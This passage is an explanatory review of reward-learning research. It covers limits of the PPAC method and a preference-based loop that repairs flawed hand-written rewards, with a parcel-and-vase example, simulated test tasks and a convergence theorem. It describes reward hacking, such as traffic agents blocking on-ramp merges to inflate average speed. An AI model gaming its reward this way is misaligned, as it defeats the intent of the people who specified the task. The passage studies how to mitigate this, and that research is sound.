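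PPAC assumes, however, that all the better trajectories come from one expert who performs optimally. People often rank demonstrations because no such expert is available. If the best demonstrator bumps the door sill on every trip, the saved policies will bump it more and more often, and PPAC may give a lower score to a reward that correctly penalises the bump. The method also needs enough data to estimate the value of the expert's actions. Wang and colleagues add that a high score supports a reward only within the range of the trajectories provided, so PPAC is safer for rejecting bad rewards than for approving good ones.

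### Repairing a reward from the behaviour it produces

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* turns the expert's review of trained behaviour into an automatic loop. Its method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, starts from a reward that a person wrote and learns a correction g for each step:

r̂(s, a, s′) = r_written(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′).

In each round, the program trains a policy on the current reward, and the expert compares the policy's trajectories with those of a *reference policy*, such as an existing system or an imitation of human behaviour. The program then refits the correction g to all the comparisons so far. The loss keeps g close to zero on pairs that the written reward ranks correctly. If the written reward ranks a pair wrongly, the loss keeps g close to zero on the better trajectory, so the correction mostly lowers the reward of the worse one.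 These restrictions weaken over the rounds in case the written reward is wrong in other ways.

Suppose the written reward gives 1 point per parcel and −3 per broken vase. The robot makes trip E, with six parcels and one broken vase, which scores 3. The reference policy makes trip C, with two parcels and no broken vases, which scores 2, but the expert prefers C. To match this preference, the repair has to lower E's score by more than 1 point, and it does so mainly on steps that C doesn't share.

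The tests used simulations of pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing, motorway traffic and a small grid where an agent waters tomatoes. Each written reward had a known flaw. The traffic reward, for instance, favored a high average speed, so automated cars blocked others from joining at the on-ramp. The repaired rewards produced policies that outperformed the reference policy in all four tasks. In every task except traffic, the method did significantly better than each competing method in at least one round, and none overtook it after the first round of questions. Each result is the average of three runs, and a program with access to the true reward answered the questions.

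Theorem 4.3 guarantees, without access to the true reward, that once a further round leaves the trained policy unchanged, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy. At that point the policy scores at least as high as the reference under the repaired reward, and the repaired reward is consistent with every comparison the expert has made between the two.

The theorem assumes that the expert ranks by regret and without error, that the questions cover every trajectory either policy can produce, and that the program finds the best policy for each reward. The experiments did not meet all of these conditions, because the simulated expert ranked by total reward and made random errors. The theorem also guarantees only a match with the reference policy, which may be poor.

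These experiments all started from hand-written rewards. The same repair loop could start from a reward learned from ranked demonstrations, but that reward's errors may be messier than a single overlooked factor. Even a repaired reward can fail with further training. In the insulin task, results eventually got worse when training ran longer than it had during the repair process, so the expert would need to review the policy again after any substantial further training.
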